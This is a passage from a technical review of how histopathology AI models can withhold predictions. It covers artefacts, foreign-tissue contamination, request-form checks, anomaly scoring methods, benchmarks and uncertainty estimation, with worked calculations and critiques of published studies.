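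Comparison with random sampling, a weak baseline, exaggerates the gain from removing background. With its ordinary tissue finder, the same type of model averaged 0.886 on these slides. But on one cancer slide, this version gave 94.9% of the weight in its average to tiles that were mostly background, which made up only 19.5% of the input. When the researchers removed those tiles, the predicted probability of tumour fell from 96% to 15%, and the model missed a cancer it had correctly identified before. Because cleaning the input of a finished model can introduce errors, developers should test the model and the quality check together.

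In a second experiment, on lung cancer, excluding every tile with any artefact shrank the pool of training tiles by 43%, from 45,211 to 25,748. Models trained on equal numbers of tiles reached 87.4% accuracy with strict exclusion, 89.2% with an artefact limit of either 1% or 5%, and 88.0% with no limit. The test set came from only ten patients, so I wouldn't read much into these differences.

Developers can also train a model to tolerate damage. In a third experiment, the researchers pasted real artefacts onto training images for a model that outlines tumours. On heavily damaged test images, its average Dice score rose from 0.836 to 0.896, with almost no change on the original images. The researchers had created the damage in the test images the same way, so the improvement is probably overstated. All three experiments used stored images, and none measured the effect on diagnoses or on the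 number of rescans.

### Tissue from another patient

A slide can also contain a fragment of someone else's tissue, which pathologists call a floater. It may come from a poorly cleaned tool or from the water bath in which technicians float the sections. Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, cite earlier surveys that found foreign tissue on up to 3% of slides, with 0.4% of the contaminants posing a high risk of misdiagnosis. A laboratory that makes a million slides a year would therefore have up to 30,000 contaminated slides, 120 of them high-risk. Pathologists learn early in training to recognise foreign tissue and ignore it.

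Irmakci and colleagues tested whether models ignore contaminating tissue. They built three models for the placenta and one for prostate cancer, then added tiles of other tissue to the patients' own tiles, which they left unchanged. Every model performed worse with at least one contaminant. For example, adding one prostate tile per 100 placenta tiles lowered a placenta model's balanced accuracy from 0.74 to 0.69.

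The prostate model was especially sensitive to bladder tissue. At baseline it raised false alarms on 20 of 314 benign cases. Adding random bladder tiles, one for every ten prostate tiles, raised this to about 51 cases. The researchers then picked the ten bladder tiles that the model weighted most heavily, a total of 0.033 square millimetres of tissue, and added them to every case. The false-positive rate rose to about 97%. This was a worst case, since they selected the tiles for their effect. The bladder slide also contained a low-grade tumour, but that is not evidence of cancer in the patient's prostate.

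The pooling step causes this. If ten foreign tiles receive 60% of the weight, all the patient's own tiles share the remaining 40%, and the calculation includes no check that the tiles come from the same organ.

Irmakci and colleagues doubt that a screening model could solve the problem. It would have to recognise every tissue in every state of disease without rejecting rare forms of the disease in question, and they argue that a model able to do this would make the specialised one unnecessary. I think this goes too far. A screener that could only tell organs apart would be useful even if it couldn't grade a cancer, and whole slides of the wrong organ are comparatively easy to spot. The argument is stronger for small fragments, especially of diseased tissue. The later study by Parreño Centeno and colleagues groups floaters with all other artefacts in a single category, so one cannot tell from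 its scores how many floaters the software catches.

### Checks that use the request form

Some reasons to withhold a prediction are available before anyone scans the slide. The doctor who takes a biopsy sends a request form with it, which usually gives some clinical details. Software could check the organ recorded for each specimen and exclude specimens from organs the model doesn't cover. People sometimes do this by hand, as when evaluators in NHS Wales removed non-gastric cases. The clinical details could also show that a biopsy is too risky to automate even if it comes from an organ the model covers.

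Shenoy, James and colleagues (2025) are developing software for biopsies of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. In *Duodenal Biopsy Audit*, they examined records from Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge to learn what the software would encounter. Of 6,245 biopsies over 18 months, 73.76% were normal and 8.84% were in the spectrum of coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. They estimate that a tool that recognises only those two categories could reduce pathologists' workload on these biopsies by up to 80%.

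The audit counted 40 biopsies (0.64%) as dysplastic (precancerous) or malignant, including 28 carcinomas and six lymphomas. A tool that could only answer "normal" or "coeliac disease" would misclassify all 40, but its overall accuracy would barely change.

Shenoy and colleagues therefore went back to the request forms of patients with serious or rare conditions and looked for key words that could send similar biopsies straight to a pathologist. This check doesn't use the image, so it could catch a cancer that the model would classify as normal. But it depends on what the doctor knew and wrote down. Among 227 biopsies with a raised number of immune cells in the lining, an ambiguous finding, 23 arrived with no clinical information. The audit identified the key words from past cases and did not test them as a filter on new ones. If the key words caught 30 of the 40 dysplastic or malignant biopsies,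 ten would still reach the model.

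## Scoring how far a slide lies from the training data

A biopsy with a rare cancer can pass every check on image quality and tissue type, and there may be nothing unusual on its request form. Only the tissue's appearance then distinguishes it from the training slides. An anomaly score measures that difference for a tile or a whole slide. The main advantage of most anomaly scores is that they need no examples of the disease they are meant to detect, since nobody can collect examples of every disease that might occur.

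### Distance between features

Many scores start from a tile's features, which are usually a long list of numbers. One model that Kahya and colleagues used produces 512 per tile, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the training set consists of four tiles with the features (6, 4), (6, 6), (14, 4) and (14, 6). The first number varies a lot among ordinary tiles, perhaps because it depends on how dark the stain is, while the second varies little.

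The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a new tile's features $h$ to those of the $k$-th closest training tile, $h_{(k)}$:

$$s_{\text{NN}} = \lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training tiles, where $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

$$s_{\text{M}} = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

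In the example the two features are uncorrelated, so the formula divides each difference from the mean by that feature's standard deviation (4 for the first, 1 for the second) before combining them. With $k=1$, three new tiles would score as follows:

| New tile | Features | Plain distance to the mean | Nearest-neighbour score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (16, 5) | 6.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
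| B | (10, 9) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| C | (10, 5) | 0 | 4.1 | 0 |

Tile A lies farthest from the mean, but only in the direction in which ordinary tiles vary. Tile B is closer, but its second feature is well outside the usual range. Both scores rank B as more anomalous than A, while the plain distance wrongly ranks A higher.

Tile C sits at the mean, halfway between two groups of training tiles, and resembles neither. Its Mahalanobis distance is zero, and only the nearest-neighbour score would flag it. This can happen whenever a training set mixes several kinds of tissue, such as normal and inflamed stomach lining. Developers therefore usually compute a separate mean for each class and use the smallest distance. The nearest-neighbour score avoids the problem, but the software has to store the training features and search them for every new tile. Distance-aware networks make the classifier's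 confidence depend on a distance of this kind.

### Energy, reconstruction and stand-in anomalies

The energy score needs only the raw scores $f_c$ that the classifier gives to each diagnosis:

$$E = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c}$$

A higher energy means a more anomalous input. The typical lung adenocarcinoma from the earlier example, with raw scores of 5 and 2, has an energy of −5.05. The lymphoma, with raw scores of −4 and −7, has an energy of 3.95. Softmax gave both slides 95%, but their energies differ because energy also reflects the overall level of the raw scores. Calculating the energy takes almost no computation, but the result depends entirely on the classifier. If the classifier gave the lymphoma scores of 5 and 2, its energy would also be −5.05.

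Reconstruction works on the image. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a tile into a short code and then rebuilds the tile from it. If developers train it only on ordinary tissue, it should rebuild ordinary tissue well and unfamiliar tissue badly. The score is the average squared difference between the $n$ original pixels $x_j$ and the rebuilt ones $\hat{x}_j$:

$$s_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

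Suppose a tile has four pixels with brightnesses 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.7, where the dark one belongs to an abnormal nucleus. The autoencoder rebuilds that pixel as 0.6 and the others exactly, so the mean squared error is 0.04. A healthy tile with a fine texture, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, has the same error if the autoencoder blurs it to 0.7 throughout.

Outlier exposure turns the problem into ordinary classification. The developers collect stand-in anomalies, images that differ from ordinary tissue but are easy to obtain in large numbers, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. It outputs a probability $s$ that a tile is anomalous, and training minimises the penalty

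$$L = -y\log s - (1-y)\log(1-s)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a stand-in and 0 for an ordinary tile. A score of 0.1 costs 0.11 on an ordinary tile but 2.30 on a stand-in. After training, $s$ is the anomaly score. The hope is that a boundary tight enough to exclude the stand-ins will also exclude diseases that were never in the training data.

### From tile scores to a slide score

A diagnostic model learns how much weight to give each tile. Anomaly detectors usually combine tile scores by a fixed rule instead, because they have no anomalous slides to learn weights from.

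The rule for combining tile scores matters most for small lesions. Suppose a biopsy has 1,000 tiles and a lymphoma occupies 20 of them. The lymphoma tiles score 0.9 and the rest 0.1, so the average is 0.116. A healthy biopsy with a slightly darker stain, whose tiles all score 0.12, has a higher average. No threshold on the average could flag the lymphoma slide without also flagging the healthy one. The maximum is too sensitive to single tiles, so a slide with a speck of dust on one tile that scores 0.95 would rank above the lymphoma slide.

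A common compromise is to average only the $m$ highest tile scores:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_{(i)}$$

If $m$ is 10% of the tiles, the lymphoma slide scores 0.26, the darker healthy slide 0.12 and the dusty one about 0.11. At 20%, the lymphoma slide's score drops to 0.18. A lesion that fills only one tile would still go undetected, with a slide score of 0.108. Choosing the percentage therefore amounts to guessing how large the lesions will be.

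### Rare findings in stomach and colon biopsies

In *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, Dippel and colleagues applied these ideas to the range of diseases seen in routine hospital work. The ten most common findings in their stomach and colon biopsies made up about 90% of cases. The remaining 10% included 56 diseases, many of them cancers. They aimed to detect all 56 without training the software on any of them.

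The team collected 5,423 slides. The Charité hospital in Berlin provided 1,973 biopsies with common findings, 200 with infrequent ones (100 for each organ studied) and 2,901 slides of other organs. A hospital in Munich provided another 349 biopsies. For each organ studied, the team trained an outlier-exposure classifier to separate tiles with common findings from tiles that stood in for anomalies. Half of these stand-ins came from other parts of the digestive tract and half from organs such as the prostate, kidney, liver and lung. Because muscle and connective tissue look similar across organs, the team removed stand-in tiles that were too similar to the ordinary ones. Each slide's score was the mean of the top 10% of its tile scores.

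On the Berlin slides, outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 0.950 for the stomach and 0.910 for the colon. A nearest-neighbour score did almost as well, at 0.950 and 0.898, with features from CTransPath, an encoder trained on pathology slides. In a side experiment, the same kind of score reached only 0.739 and 0.664 with features from a network trained on everyday photographs. An autoencoder reached 0.637 and 0.656. The quality of the features evidently mattered more than the choice between outlier exposure and nearest neighbours.

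The choice of stand-ins mattered too. Dippel and colleagues compared several sets on a single split of the data:

| Stand-in anomalies | AUROC, stomach | AUROC, colon |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 0.752 | 0.522 |
| Cancer slides from a public archive | 0.888 | 0.827 |
| Kidney slides from the same hospital | 0.883 | 0.868 |
| Small-intestine slides | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| All tissue types combined | 0.944 | 0.915 |

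The classifier learned to tell biopsies from photographs almost at once, so the photographs taught it little about tissue. The archive slides came from other laboratories, so the classifier could identify them by differences in staining or resolution. Small intestine looks so much like stomach and colon that the classifier had to learn finer distinctions. The number of ordinary slides was less of a constraint, since performance levelled off at around 100.

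The researchers expect their method to detect any primary or metastatic cancer in these organs, even types outside their test set. The evidence for this is weaker than the AUROC suggests. Of the 31 malignant colon slides from Berlin, 23 were colorectal adenocarcinomas, the usual cancer there. The 60 malignant stomach slides covered 19 diagnoses, nine of them with a single slide each. Cancers did get the highest scores of any group, which is encouraging, but one slide of hepatoid adenocarcinoma is little evidence of how the method would score another.

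Without retraining, the model reached an AUROC of 0.945 on the Munich stomach slides and 0.859 on the colon slides. Munich used a different scanner, so this does test transfer. However, the team made the test somewhat easier by leaving out slides with pronounced tears of a kind that Berlin's laboratory did not produce, and by matching the severity of inflammation in the colon cases to Berlin's. Averaging each tile's score over five randomly cropped and recoloured copies also helped, raising the Munich AUROC for the stomach from 0.876 to 0.925 while barely changing the Berlin figure.

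As with the chest X-ray model, a good AUROC at the new hospital doesn't mean the old threshold would still work. If scores were higher in Munich, a threshold from Berlin might flag nearly every slide there.

### How many biopsies could the software clear?

For the Berlin slides, Dippel and colleagues also calculated how many cases would fall below a threshold that still caught a given share of the anomalies. Such cases could count as free of infrequent findings. Because two colon conditions proved especially hard, they repeated the colon calculation without them:

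| Anomalies caught | Stomach cases cleared | Colon cases cleared | Colon cases cleared, without the two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2% | 4.2% | 22.3% |
| 99% | 51.9% | 5.0% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 72.9% | 38.2% | 85.2% |

The two conditions are pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discolouration of the colon lining, and intestinal spirochaetosis, an infection in which bacteria form a thin fuzzy line along the tissue's surface. There were three slides of each. Pathologists usually need a special stain to recognise spirochaetosis. Catching every anomaly requires a threshold below the lowest-scoring one, and almost all ordinary colon biopsies also score above that level. Allowing five misses in 100 let the threshold rise above the scores of most of these hard cases, which explains the jump from 5.0% to 38.2%.

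Removing the six slides didn't fully close the gap at full sensitivity. The calculation still included four slides of collagenous colitis and four of lymphocytic colitis, two inflammations with very subtle signs. Some changes are also hard to see in a single tile. Long-standing inflammation, for instance, can distort the arrangement of the colon's glands, and a tile may show too few of them to reveal the pattern.

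The thresholds seem to come from the evaluation slides, since Dippel and colleagues describe no separate set for choosing them. "100% sensitivity" therefore means that they placed the threshold below the lowest score among the 100 anomalies they were testing, which can be done with any scoring method, however poor. The experiment did measure how many ordinary cases scored below that threshold.

A new anomaly could score lower than all of the first 100. If it came from the same mix of diseases, the chance would be about one in 101. If 10% of biopsies had infrequent findings, roughly one case would be missed per 1,000 biopsies, and the rate could be higher with a different mix or at a different hospital. The paper's claim that up to a third of biopsies with common findings could receive an automatic diagnosis "without the risk of missing" a rarer disease is therefore too strong, and it applies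 only to stomach biopsies.

A biopsy that the detector does not flag still needs a diagnosis, since it could show normal tissue or any of several kinds of gastritis. The researchers propose pairing the detector with a classifier for the common findings, but did not test the two together. They describe the work as the first effective clinical application of anomaly detection in histopathology, though all of its results come from stored slides.

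### Newer designs

The detector that Kahya and colleagues published in August 2026, ZIO, requires no training of its own. It relies on a foundation model that places images and written descriptions in the same feature space. For each diagnosis $c$ in scope, the software computes features $t_c$ from phrases such as "the pathology image shows lung adenocarcinoma" and features $v_c$ from one example slide. It averages the two and rescales the result to length one, which gives a prototype $w_c$. A new slide with features $z$, also of length one, receives the score

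$$s = \max_c \; z^\top w_c$$

This is the similarity to the closest prototype, so here a low score marks an anomaly.

When two types of lung cancer were in scope, ZIO distinguished them from pancreatic cancers in the same public collection with an AUROC of 0.966. The AUROC was 0.911 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.836 for outlier exposure, 0.809 for the nearest-neighbour score and 0.804 for energy. At a practical threshold that accepted 95% of in-scope slides, even ZIO wrongly accepted 18.9% of the pancreatic cancers, compared with 51.1% for the Mahalanobis distance and 78.4% for energy.

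The comparison was not entirely even. Kahya and colleagues ran the rival methods on top of a small network they had trained to tell the two lung cancers apart, which may discard information that doesn't help with that task. For outlier exposure, they used 516 kidney cancer slides from a public archive as the outliers, but in the Berlin experiments, outliers from a single distant organ and from outside laboratories were both among the weaker choices.

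Small-cell, large-cell and other rare lung cancers were harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.870 for ZIO and 0.797 for the Mahalanobis distance. ZIO's AUROC was higher for benign lung conditions, at about 0.97, but those slides came from a different collection than the in-scope ones, so some of the difference between the two sets of slides may come from how the tissue was prepared.

ZIO can also work from tiles, but it pools them in the opposite way to the Berlin detector. For each diagnosis, it averages the ten best-matching tiles, and it flags the slide only if even those match poorly. If a slide shows a large, ordinary adenocarcinoma with a small lymphoma beside it, the adenocarcinoma supplies the ten tiles and the lymphoma has no effect on the score. The method is therefore suited to checking whether a slide contains one of the expected cancers, but it can't establish that the slide contains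 nothing else. On rare brain tumours, the tile version was also much weaker than the version that used whole-slide features (an AUROC of 0.749 against 0.926 for the broadest set of anomalies), perhaps because single tiles lack context.

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *StaDis*, took a different approach. Their Stability Distance makes a slightly altered copy $\tilde{x}$ of an image $x$ and measures how far apart the features $\phi$ of the two lie:

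$$s_{\text{SD}} = d\big(\phi(x), \phi(\tilde{x})\big)$$

The score needs no retraining and works with any encoder. The researchers tested it on abnormal tissue, rare cases and frozen sections, which laboratories prepare quickly during surgery and which look different from ordinary slides. It ranked first in 23 of 38 experiments and second in another ten.

The most detailed of the newer detectors works on mouse livers, which drug developers examine for signs that a compound is toxic. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, trained a model to label each pixel as healthy or as one of several known lesions. The software then measures the Mahalanobis distance to the mean of the predicted class and compares it with a threshold for that class alone:

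$$\tau_c = Q_p\big(s_{\text{M}} \mid \text{predicted class } c\big)$$

Here $Q_p$ is the distance below which a share $p$ of the pixels in that class fall. The researchers set $p$ to 99.6%. Separate thresholds make sense because pixels of some known lesions lie much farther from their class mean than healthy pixels do. The software labeled 28.1% of known-lesion pixels as unknown with a single threshold, but only 3.6% with one per class.

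The final system misclassified 0.16% of abnormal pixels as healthy, averaged over the types of abnormality, and flagged 0.35% of healthy pixels as abnormal. To test unknown abnormalities, the team used two categories they had kept out of training, dying single cells and artefacts. Using separate thresholds raised the share of these pixels that the software labeled as a known lesion from 0.7% to 10.5%. A toxicologist can accept that because any lesion prompts a closer look, but in a diagnostic system it would be a serious error, equivalent to reporting a lymphoma as a carcinoma.

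Even a false-alarm rate of 0.35% would flag some pixels on practically every healthy liver slide, because each slide has so many pixels. When a pathologist checked six slides from untreated mice, most false alarms lay at the tissue's edge or covered only part of a nucleus. Graf and colleagues suggest ignoring edges and very small spots, which would itself be a pooling rule.

### Does any method win consistently?

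Researchers who propose a detector usually find that it outperforms other detectors on tests they chose. Two benchmarks comparing a range of existing methods gave less encouraging results.

In *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology*, Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested 23 methods on images of colon, kidney and lymph node, as well as on synthetic images and photographs of industrial parts. No method was best on every dataset. DFM, which models the distribution of features, had an AUROC of 0.995 on large colon images but 0.515, barely better than guessing, on breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes. PANDA, which adjusts the features so that ordinary tissue forms a compact cluster, was the most dependable on real tissue, with an average AUROC of 0.882, but several other methods did better on the synthetic images.

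Methods that model the distribution of features averaged 0.692, distillation methods 0.600, and reconstruction methods 0.564. Distillation methods train one network to imitate another on ordinary images, then flag the images on which the two disagree. Reconstruction's poor result matches the Berlin autoencoder's. Cui and colleagues attribute it to the networks sometimes rebuilding abnormal tissue well and blurring normal tissue, as in the four-pixel example.

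Several choices outside the method affected the results. Colon disease was easier to detect in large images (an average AUROC of 0.767) than in small ones (0.640), while kidney disease was slightly easier to detect in small ones. Swapping the definitions of normal and abnormal could also have a large effect. The researchers pasted circles onto normal tissue, densely on some images and sparsely on others. On the large synthetic images, the average AUROC was 0.792 when the dense pattern counted as normal and 0.551 when the sparse one did.

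Results also depended on when training stopped. On real tissue, the average was 0.679 when the researchers used known anomalies to choose the stopping point and 0.626 when they used the final version. A hospital that wants to catch diseases nobody has sampled can't properly choose the stopping point this way. The team used default settings throughout, so careful tuning might raise some of these figures, but it would be limited by the same shortage of anomalies.

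In *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (MICCAI 2024), Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava compared scores that developers can add to a trained classifier. They left some tissue classes out of training and tested whether each score could detect them. The ranking of the scores changed with the data, the type of network and its pretraining. On breast tumours, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.834 with a network pretrained on pathology images, but 0.489, slightly worse than guessing, with the same type of network pretrained on everyday photographs.

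Their best general choice for unfamiliar classes was virtual-logit matching (ViM), which adds to the energy score a measure of how far the features stray from the directions in which training features vary most. Oh and colleagues left out outlier exposure because they thought suitable stand-in anomalies for pathology would be hard or even impossible to collect. The Berlin team used routine slides from other organs, which suggests that this view was too pessimistic, at least for a hospital with a large archive.

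Overall, feature-based scores did better than reconstruction-based scores in the two benchmarks, but the results don't identify a detector that a laboratory could adopt without testing it on its own tissue. Both benchmarks used mainly cropped images, so they don't directly measure performance on whole slides.

### When an unusual slide has the right diagnosis

Graf and colleagues found healthy mouse liver among the tissue their detector flagged. Its cells had little glycogen, a stored sugar, so they looked denser and pinker than most of the training examples. The detector measured this difference correctly, but the difference was not a sign of disease.

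Artefacts can have the same effect. In the Berlin study, tile scores separated artefacts from ordinary tissue with an AUROC of 0.756 for the stomach and 0.809 for the colon. These values are lower than those for real anomalies, and Dippel and colleagues concluded that artefacts had no major influence on their results. But both values are well above 0.5, so artefacts tend to score higher than ordinary tissue, even where they wouldn't change the diagnosis.

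Stains and scanners also shift the score. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* describes an experiment in which Filiot and colleagues processed the same slides with different stains and scanners and obtained substantially different features. A distance that counts every feature would rise even if the classifier had learned to ignore the stain and still gave the right answer.

Oh and colleagues measured this gap directly. They blurred, recoloured and otherwise damaged tiles from classes that the model knew, then asked whether each score was higher on the tiles the model got wrong. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 100% when the score singles out the errors perfectly and 0% when it is no better than chance. For one network and a set of colorectal tissue, the results were:

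| Score | Spotting unfamiliar classes (AUROC) | Spotting errors on damaged tiles (rejection ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| ViM | 0.927 | 30.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.921 | 23.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.908 | 43.6% |
| Energy, with extreme features cut off | 0.867 | 50.6% |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.856 | 61.4% |

The order is almost exactly reversed. The Mahalanobis distance was among the best at recognising new kinds of tissue and the worst of the five at predicting mistakes on familiar kinds. The plain softmax probability showed the opposite pattern. The difference nearly vanished with some other networks, but the researchers saw the same tendency overall.

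Distance scores and softmax probabilities probably detect different problems because a distance responds to any change in the features, while the softmax probability responds only to changes that affect the choice between diagnoses. Softmax therefore helps identify borderline cases but misses a lymphoma that resembles a carcinoma. Oh and colleagues found that using ViM to detect unfamiliar tissue and softmax to detect errors matched or outperformed an ensemble of four networks while using a fraction of the computation.

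## Estimating the model's uncertainty about a slide

An anomaly score doesn't flag slides that resemble the training slides but are hard to diagnose, so the system also needs an uncertainty score. To be usable for withholding predictions, that score has to be higher on the slides the model gets wrong than on those it gets right. A threshold that the developers chose in advance also has to separate the two groups on new slides, and many studies don't test whether it does.

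### Ambiguous tissue and missing training data

Data (or aleatoric) uncertainty arises when the stained tissue does not contain enough information for a diagnosis, so adding more H&E slides to the training set would not resolve it. For example, a poorly differentiated lung tumour may have neither the glands typical of adenocarcinoma nor the keratin typical of squamous cell carcinoma. As Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) note in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, guidelines recommend extra stains for two proteins, p40 and TTF1, to tell these cancers apart.

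In other cases the slide shows enough for a diagnosis, but the model has had too few similar examples to learn from. This is called model (or epistemic) uncertainty. Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, trained a network on Dutch slides to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, then tested it on Swedish ones. About 70% of breast cancers are ductal carcinomas and roughly 10% are lobular. On tiles, the network's AUROC was 0.98 for ductal carcinoma but only about 0.90 for lobular. Training on more lobular slides should reduce the uncertainty but might not remove it entirely, since lobular carcinoma spreads in less obvious patterns and pathologists also find it harder to detect.

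The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. A pathologist may need another stain to diagnose the ambiguous lung tumour, but could often diagnose the lobular carcinoma from the same slide the model failed on.

Researchers try to separate them by getting several predictions for the same slide, from different models or from repeated runs of one model. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the diagnoses:

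$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

It is 0 when one diagnosis has all the probability and 1 when two diagnoses have 50% each. With $K$ predictions $p^{(k)}$ and their average $\bar p$, the split is

$$u_{\text{total}} = H(\bar p), \qquad u_{\text{data}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H\big(p^{(k)}\big), \qquad u_{\text{model}} = u_{\text{total}} - u_{\text{data}}$$

Suppose a lung model runs four times on each of three slides:

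| Slide | Probability of adenocarcinoma in each run | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous tumour | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Rare subtype | 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Lymphoma | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The first two slides have the same average, 50%, but the runs disagree only on the second. The method fails on the lymphoma slide, where model uncertainty should be high because lymphoma is absent from the training data. The formula gives zero because all four runs make the same mistake.

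### Scores from a single run

The top-class probability is the softmax probability of the diagnosis that the model reports. It takes the least computation of any score because it needs no extra run of the model. It is often lower for wrong diagnoses than for correct ones, but it misses cases like the lymphoma.

Entropy also needs only one run. With two diagnoses, it ranks slides in exactly the same order as the top-class probability, so it adds nothing. With more than two, the rankings can differ. If a prostate model gives 50% to grade 2 and 50% to grade 3, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives 50% to grade 2 and 10% to each of the other four grades and to "benign", the top probability is still 50%, but the entropy is 2.16 bits. The second slide is more worrying because the model has not ruled anything out. Even so, in *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological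 images under domain shift*, Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2023) compared top-class probability with entropy and with the variance between runs, and judged top-class probability well suited to selecting cases to withhold.

Pathologists may also see the probability itself, so its calibration matters too. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It groups the $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size $n_b$:

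$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to its predictions on 60 slides and is right on 80% of them, then assigns 70% confidence on another 40 slides and is right on 75%. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the share of slides in each group, is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

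Temperature scaling is the standard correction. Developers divide all the raw scores by one number $T$ before the softmax, and choose $T$ on labeled slides that they kept out of training:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/T}}$$

With a $T$ of 2, the model's confidence drops from 95% to 82% for both the lung adenocarcinoma with raw scores of 5 and 2 and the lymphoma with raw scores of −4 and −7. With two diagnoses, scaling never changes how the slides rank by confidence, so it can't help find errors. A threshold of 82% after scaling flags the same slides as a threshold of 95% did before.

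Scaling can also make calibration worse. In *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification*, Sunitha and Vellingiri (2026) trained a network that was 94% accurate but underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.247. The fitted temperature of 1.37 lowered its confidence further and raised the error to 0.327. They attribute this to the fitting method, which they say assumes that a model is overconfident. This explanation is doubtful, because the same method would normally choose a temperature below 1 for an underconfident model. The result is a good reason to check calibration after scaling, though it is weak evidence against scaling in general.

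### Scores from repeated runs

Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each step so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the model repeatedly on the same tile and measures how much the answers vary, often by their standard deviation. Published studies use 10 to 50 runs per tile. At 30 runs per tile, a slide with 1,000 tiles needs 30,000 runs, although the software can save time by repeating only the layers from the first dropout layer onward. The method fails when switching off units barely changes the output, because every slide then gets a similar, low uncertainty score.

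Test-time augmentation changes the image instead, running the model on flipped, rotated or recoloured copies. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues used 50 copies and point out that the method works even with a commercial product whose network the hospital can't alter.

A deep ensemble is a set of networks, usually five, trained on the same data from different random starting points. An ensemble of five requires five rounds of training and five runs per tile. In tests by Pocevičiūtė and colleagues, ensembles performed best overall, closely followed by test-time augmentation. Their uncertainty scores detected between 70% and 90% of the model's errors, but a laboratory can't tell from that figure alone how many correct answers it would also have to withhold.

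Networks trained on the same data can have the same gaps in what they learn. *Contrastive Deep Encoding Enables Uncertainty-aware Machine-learning-assisted Histopathology* (2023) tested ensembles with different amounts of labeled data. Most wrong predictions had high uncertainty when all the labels were used, but some had low uncertainty when only 1% were used. The uncertainty score can therefore be least reliable where training data are scarce, which is where model uncertainty matters most.

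### A network whose confidence falls with distance

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) needs only one run of the network to estimate uncertainty. It changes an ordinary network in two places so that confidence is lower for tiles farther from the training data.

The first change is to the hidden layers. An ordinary classifier may give a lymphoma and a carcinoma almost identical features, and no score that uses those features could then separate them. In many networks, each block of layers adds a correction to its input $x$ to produce an output $h(x)$. Spectral normalisation limits the weights so that, for any two inputs, the corrections differ by at most a fraction $c$ of the distance between the inputs, with $c$ below 1. The distance between the outputs then stays within fixed limits:

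$$(1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

If $c$ is 0.5, two tiles that start 10 units apart end up between 5 and 15 units apart, so they can't merge. The guarantee is looser in practice because real networks also contain other kinds of layers, and because after ten such blocks the lower limit is only about a thousandth of the original distance.

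The second change replaces the last layer, because an ordinary network's raw scores can keep growing far from the training data, as Hein and colleagues showed. A Gaussian process layer instead adds up similarities to the training tiles:

$$f(h) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2/(2\ell^2)}$$

Here $h_i$ stands for the features of training tile $i$, $\alpha_i$ is a weight set by training, and $\ell$ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. Far from every training tile, all the terms are close to zero, and so is the score. The layer also produces a variance $v$, which is small near the training tiles and largest far away from them. With two diagnoses, the usual formula uses it to pull the probability further toward 50%:

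$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}}$$

A tile close to the training data, with a score of 3 and a variance of 0.1, gets a probability of 95%. If its similarity to the training tiles were a tenth as high, the score would be 0.3 and the variance about 1, which gives a probability of 56%. Comparing each new tile with every training tile would be slow, so SNGP approximates the similarities with a fixed set of random cosine functions.

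*Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (Meleti and Nirschl, 2026) compares SNGP with an ordinary network and with ten-run dropout. The comparison used six datasets of small images of white blood cells, amyloid plaques (protein deposits in the brain) and colorectal tissue, with heart tissue as a further test. SNGP was about as accurate as the other two methods and took 0.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.19 for the ordinary network and 1.46 for dropout.

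After training on one laboratory's blood cells, SNGP separated those images from the other datasets with an AUROC between 0.97 and 1.00. The other two methods scored between 0.39 and 0.96. After training on amyloid plaques, SNGP scored 0.85 to 0.96 on unrelated images but 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, on plaques from another source.

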